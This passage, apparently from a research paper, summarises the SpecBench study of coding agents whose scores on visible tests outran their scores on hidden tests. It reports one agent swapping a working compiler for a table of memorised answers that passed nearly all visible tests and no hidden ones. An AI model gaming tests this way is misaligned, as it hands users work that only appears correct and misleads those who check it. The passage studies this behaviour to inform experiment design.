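In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) followed coding agents as they searched for programs that passed a visible set of tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Longer search did not reliably close the gap between the two scores, and widened it in several settings. In one run, the agent found a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, then replaced it with a table of memorised answers that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Yet stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones. An experiment on hidden harm should therefore vary the amount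 of search and the ability of the model separately, because the two may have opposite effects on the harm.
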